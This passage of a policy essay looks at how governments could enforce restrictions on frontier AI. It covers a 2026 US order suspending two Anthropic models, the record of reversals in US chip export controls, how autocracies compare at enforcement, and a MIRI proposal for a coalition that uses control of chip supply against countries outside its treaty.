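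The procedure was much less impressive, because Anthropic got no hearing before the order took effect and had no published standard to show what it had done wrong. Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms allowing use for "any lawful purpose" and asked for exemptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was challenging in court when the June letter arrived.

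The evidence for retaliation is mixed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, but DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which suggests a wider worry about hacking. Whatever the motive, the dispute shows a risk in supplier control. A government that can shut down a company's main product without giving reasons can use that power to win other disputes with the company, including over whether the company will help monitor the public.

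The order also affected people who had nothing to do with the flaw. Legion argued that it became less likely to survive with each day it went without Fable, though it had only had the model for three days. The labs also depend heavily on foreign researchers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs as high as 70 per cent. Many of those people are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover, so the share it locked out must have been smaller.

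The order also gave companies a reason to find out who their users were. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to consider checking the nationality of people who use AI models, and to look for internal tools and automated agents that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. If such orders became common, rules addressed to a few labs would lead thousands of employers to check their workers' nationality.

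This pressure came from the distinction between Americans and foreigners. A ban that closed a model to everyone would need no identity checks, because the owner could comply by switching it off, as Anthropic did. The owner would need the checks again if the ban exempted some users, such as licensed hospitals or safety researchers.

A clear standard for restricting models would leave less room for abuse. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two. A government could restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that existing tools don't, or it could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the first standard. A ban on autonomous AI would have to use the second, because otherwise every lab could defend a forbidden model by pointing to a rival's model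 with the same ability.

The second standard is also easier to apply, because officials only have to test the model under review. Hoefer doubts that the agencies know enough about the world's other models to make the comparison the first standard requires. But a standard based on ability alone could cover nearly every frontier model unless the law set a precise threshold. CAISI already tests models before release, but Hoefer argues that the process still lacks a published rule on which test results lead to which restrictions.

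Rozenshtein, Anthropic and Amodei all want Congress to write such rules. A fair procedure needn't make enforcement slow. In urgent cases, American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally expires after 14 days, though the judge can extend it. An AI law could let officials suspend a hosted model immediately, then give them two weeks to justify the suspension in court. In the Anthropic case, that period would have ended on 26 June. Delay matters more for open weights, because officials have to act before the lab publishes them.

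### Reversals in American chip policy

A ban has to last for years to gain time, but American controls on AI have often lasted only months. The table shows four that the government dropped or suspended.

| Measure | Start | What the government did next | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing rules for chips and model weights | January 2025 | Announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule | 4 months |
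| Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | Allowed sales in July 2025 | 3 months |
| Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of | 29 September 2025 | Suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Withdrew it on 30 June 2026 | 18 days |

Only the first of these reversals followed a change of president. In the other three cases the Trump administration reversed its own decision. It may have had good reasons, especially for the June order, but a company told to stop something might reasonably wait a few months to see whether the rule survives.

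Hasty reversals can also leave gaps. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who supports stricter controls, described one to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world. The Biden administration folded those restrictions into the Diffusion Rule, so when the next administration stopped enforcing that rule, some of the older restrictions apparently lapsed too. Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could then buy Nvidia's best chips for a year, until the bureau clarified the rules on 31 May 2026.

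Trade negotiations led the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The law firm Blank Rome notes that the suspension followed talks between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, after which China paused its limits on exports of rare earths and magnets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. China has separately paused, until 27 January, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

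China has chokepoints of its own, including about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth refining. If the United States enforced an AI ban through the same export powers it uses in trade disputes, a president could give up part of the ban in exchange for supplies of rare-earth magnets. Such a deal would be less likely under an international agreement that China had also signed, since both governments would want the controls.

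Chip suppliers also press governments to weaken controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that members of Congress added three measures on chips to the annual defence bill in July 2026. Nvidia and AMD have tried to persuade the White House to have such provisions softened or removed, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. By that logic, the concentration that makes Nvidia easy to regulate also makes it an effective lobbyist, while the millions of people a ban is meant to protect have no comparable organisation.

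Lobbying and the wish to protect the trade truce with China don't always prevent tighter controls. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for stricter chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Officials also issued the remote-access rule on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026).

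Legislation would make controls harder to drop. One bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write limits on chip exports into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive licences. A later president would need both houses of Congress to repeal it. But a president can leave a rule unenforced without repealing it. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for about 18 months after the government announced that it would rescind it. Liability depends less on the president, because victims can sue whether or not the president supports the law.

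Elections add a further risk over longer periods. A ban meant to last from 2027 until 2040 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. Assuming, purely for illustration, that it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of surviving all three. A five-year delay starting in 2027 would face only the 2028 election.

The best counterexample is the US policy, pursued with the Netherlands since 2019, of keeping the most advanced lithography machines out of China. It has outlasted two changes of president. The policy had wide support in both parties, and it helped that ASML, the company with the most to lose, is Dutch and has fewer supporters in Congress than Nvidia. A ban on autonomous AI would hurt some of the largest companies in the United States, so it would probably fare more like the chip rules.

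### How well autocracies enforce

China's government can also stop its own labs, and it has more experience reviewing models before release. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025. The agency can fine or suspend companies, and the state owns "golden shares", which typically carry special voting rights, in leading AI firms.

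Chinese companies also respond to government pressure short of a formal ban. Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200, for instance, even though it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. A lab that gives up better chips at the government's request would probably obey an order to stop publishing weights. Since Chinese labs make most of the capable open models, Beijing is better placed than Washington to cut off the supply of new ones.

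Enforcing an AI ban through chips, cloud providers and labs doesn't rely on tracking people with neck tags or cameras. China would enforce a ban on its labs much as the United States would, by giving orders to a few companies. This method therefore removes autocracies' supposed advantage without giving democracies one. Where labs are few and known to the government, the two kinds of regime look roughly equal in their ability to enforce a ban, except that an autocracy has less to fear from courts and lobbyists.

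China's ban on Bitcoin mining suggests that mass surveillance helps autocracies less than people assume, even when offenders are many and hidden, which is when it should help more. Miners run specialised chips that use a lot of electricity, so they should be fairly easy to find. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell from 44 per cent in May 2021 to zero in July, after a crackdown, but was back above 20 per cent by September. The centre locates miners by their internet addresses, and it suspected that many had kept mining throughout and used foreign connections to hide. Mining splits into small sites much more easily than frontier training does, so the comparison fits unregistered clusters and home-built agents better than big training runs.

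Local officials can also mislead the central government. Economists led by Michael Greenstone found that when China replaced manual reporting of air pollution with automatic monitors, reported levels of one pollutant immediately jumped by 35 per cent, which implies that cities had been under-reporting it. The political scientists Peter Lorentzen, Pierre Landry and John Yasuda found that Chinese cities dominated by large industrial firms were slower to publish environmental information. Big companies can evidently resist regulation even where there are no elections or free press. The Greenstone result also suggests that tamper-resistant monitoring in data centres would help an autocrat check on local officials, as well as helping foreign inspectors.

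An autocracy that breaks the ban itself doesn't need such tricks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Foreign governments learned how big it was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Democracies can also keep large secrets. The United States hid the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people, from the public and nearly all of Congress. But that was in wartime and lasted three years. An American government that broke an AI ban in peacetime would have to worry about reporters, opposition politicians and its own employees exposing it.

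Autocracies also lose information when they punish people who speak up. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19. An engineer who discovered a forbidden AI project in a state laboratory would have good reason to fear similar treatment and stay silent. Enforcement of a ban would then lose reports from insiders, one of the few checks that need no new equipment.

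Autocratic policies do not necessarily last longer than democratic ones. China kept some of the world's strictest Covid rules for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks in December 2022, after protests. Elections would not threaten an AI ban decided by one leader, but that leader could still reverse it.

### Reaching beyond the border

If democracies and autocracies control their own labs about equally well, any democratic advantage must come from controlling foreign labs. A government's cameras are little use against a lab in another country, but a government with authority over chip suppliers can deny that lab new hardware. Feith credits the restrictions on lithography with keeping China from making the most advanced chips at scale.

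MIRI has described how a coalition could use this power against countries that stay out of its proposed treaty. It would work in several stages:

1. Members stop selling AI chips and chip-making machines to non-members, whose existing chips gradually wear out.
2. Members move their own chips into monitored data centres, so that non-members can't rent them for forbidden work.
3. Members forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work for forbidden projects anywhere in the world.
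4. Countries that join get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses. Those that refuse face trade restrictions.
5. If a country still moves towards superintelligence, the coalition escalates from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying the hardware.

The first two stages build on existing US rules. The third would restrict what researchers may say and where they may work, and enforcement through suppliers is supposed to avoid such restrictions. The fifth is closer to war than to regulation and would require much more political will than a licensing system does.

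MIRI's coalition would need both the United States and China, so it wouldn't be an alliance of democracies. Without China, outsiders could still buy advanced chips there. Democracies acting alone could probably prevent a frontier project in most countries, which have few chips and no chip industry. They could slow one in China, but Huawei's expected chip output for 2026 is already enough for several training runs like Grok 4's.

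Experts disagree about how much the controls have slowed China. Feith argues that Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's, while Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Both claims can be true. A ban is meant to limit what models can do, so the narrowing gap is the more worrying finding. It doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese labs complain of chip shortages and might have caught up sooner without the controls.

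How far democracies can enforce a ban also depends on whether they agree with one another. Making a chip requires every stage of the supply chain, so one government that controls an irreplaceable stage can block production even if the others object. This gives the coalition some protection, because if the Netherlands began selling its best machines to a country outside the ban, that country would still need years to build a working chip industry. A dispute over data centres would do more immediate harm, because an ally that already has 100,000 advanced chips could leave the coalition and use them to train a forbidden model, even if the other members refused to sell it more.

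Allies already disagree about older equipment. According to Feith, China still buys enormous amounts of chip-making machinery from Japan and the Netherlands, which undercuts American companies that are barred from selling it. The MATCH Act, one of the measures in the defence bill, would push both countries to adopt American limits. If they refused, Washington could apply its own law to foreign machines that rely on American technology. That might work for a while, but it would give Dutch and Japanese companies a reason to design their products without American parts.

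The June order gave allies a similar reason to look elsewhere for models, because it treated British and Japanese users as a security risk along with everyone else. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese lab Sakana AI soon advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have other causes, such as price, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users. But if a sudden cut-off leads customers to move to models that Washington can't switch off, the next cut-off will be less effective.

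If China did join, each government would be responsible for its own companies, and the main danger would be a secret project that either government ran itself. MIRI's draft would let the coalition demand an inspection at 24 hours' notice, place auditors inside selected organisations and interview researchers. It would also offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. An American engineer could take evidence to a journalist or a member of Congress, though secrecy laws would make that risky. A Chinese engineer would probably have to leave China first.
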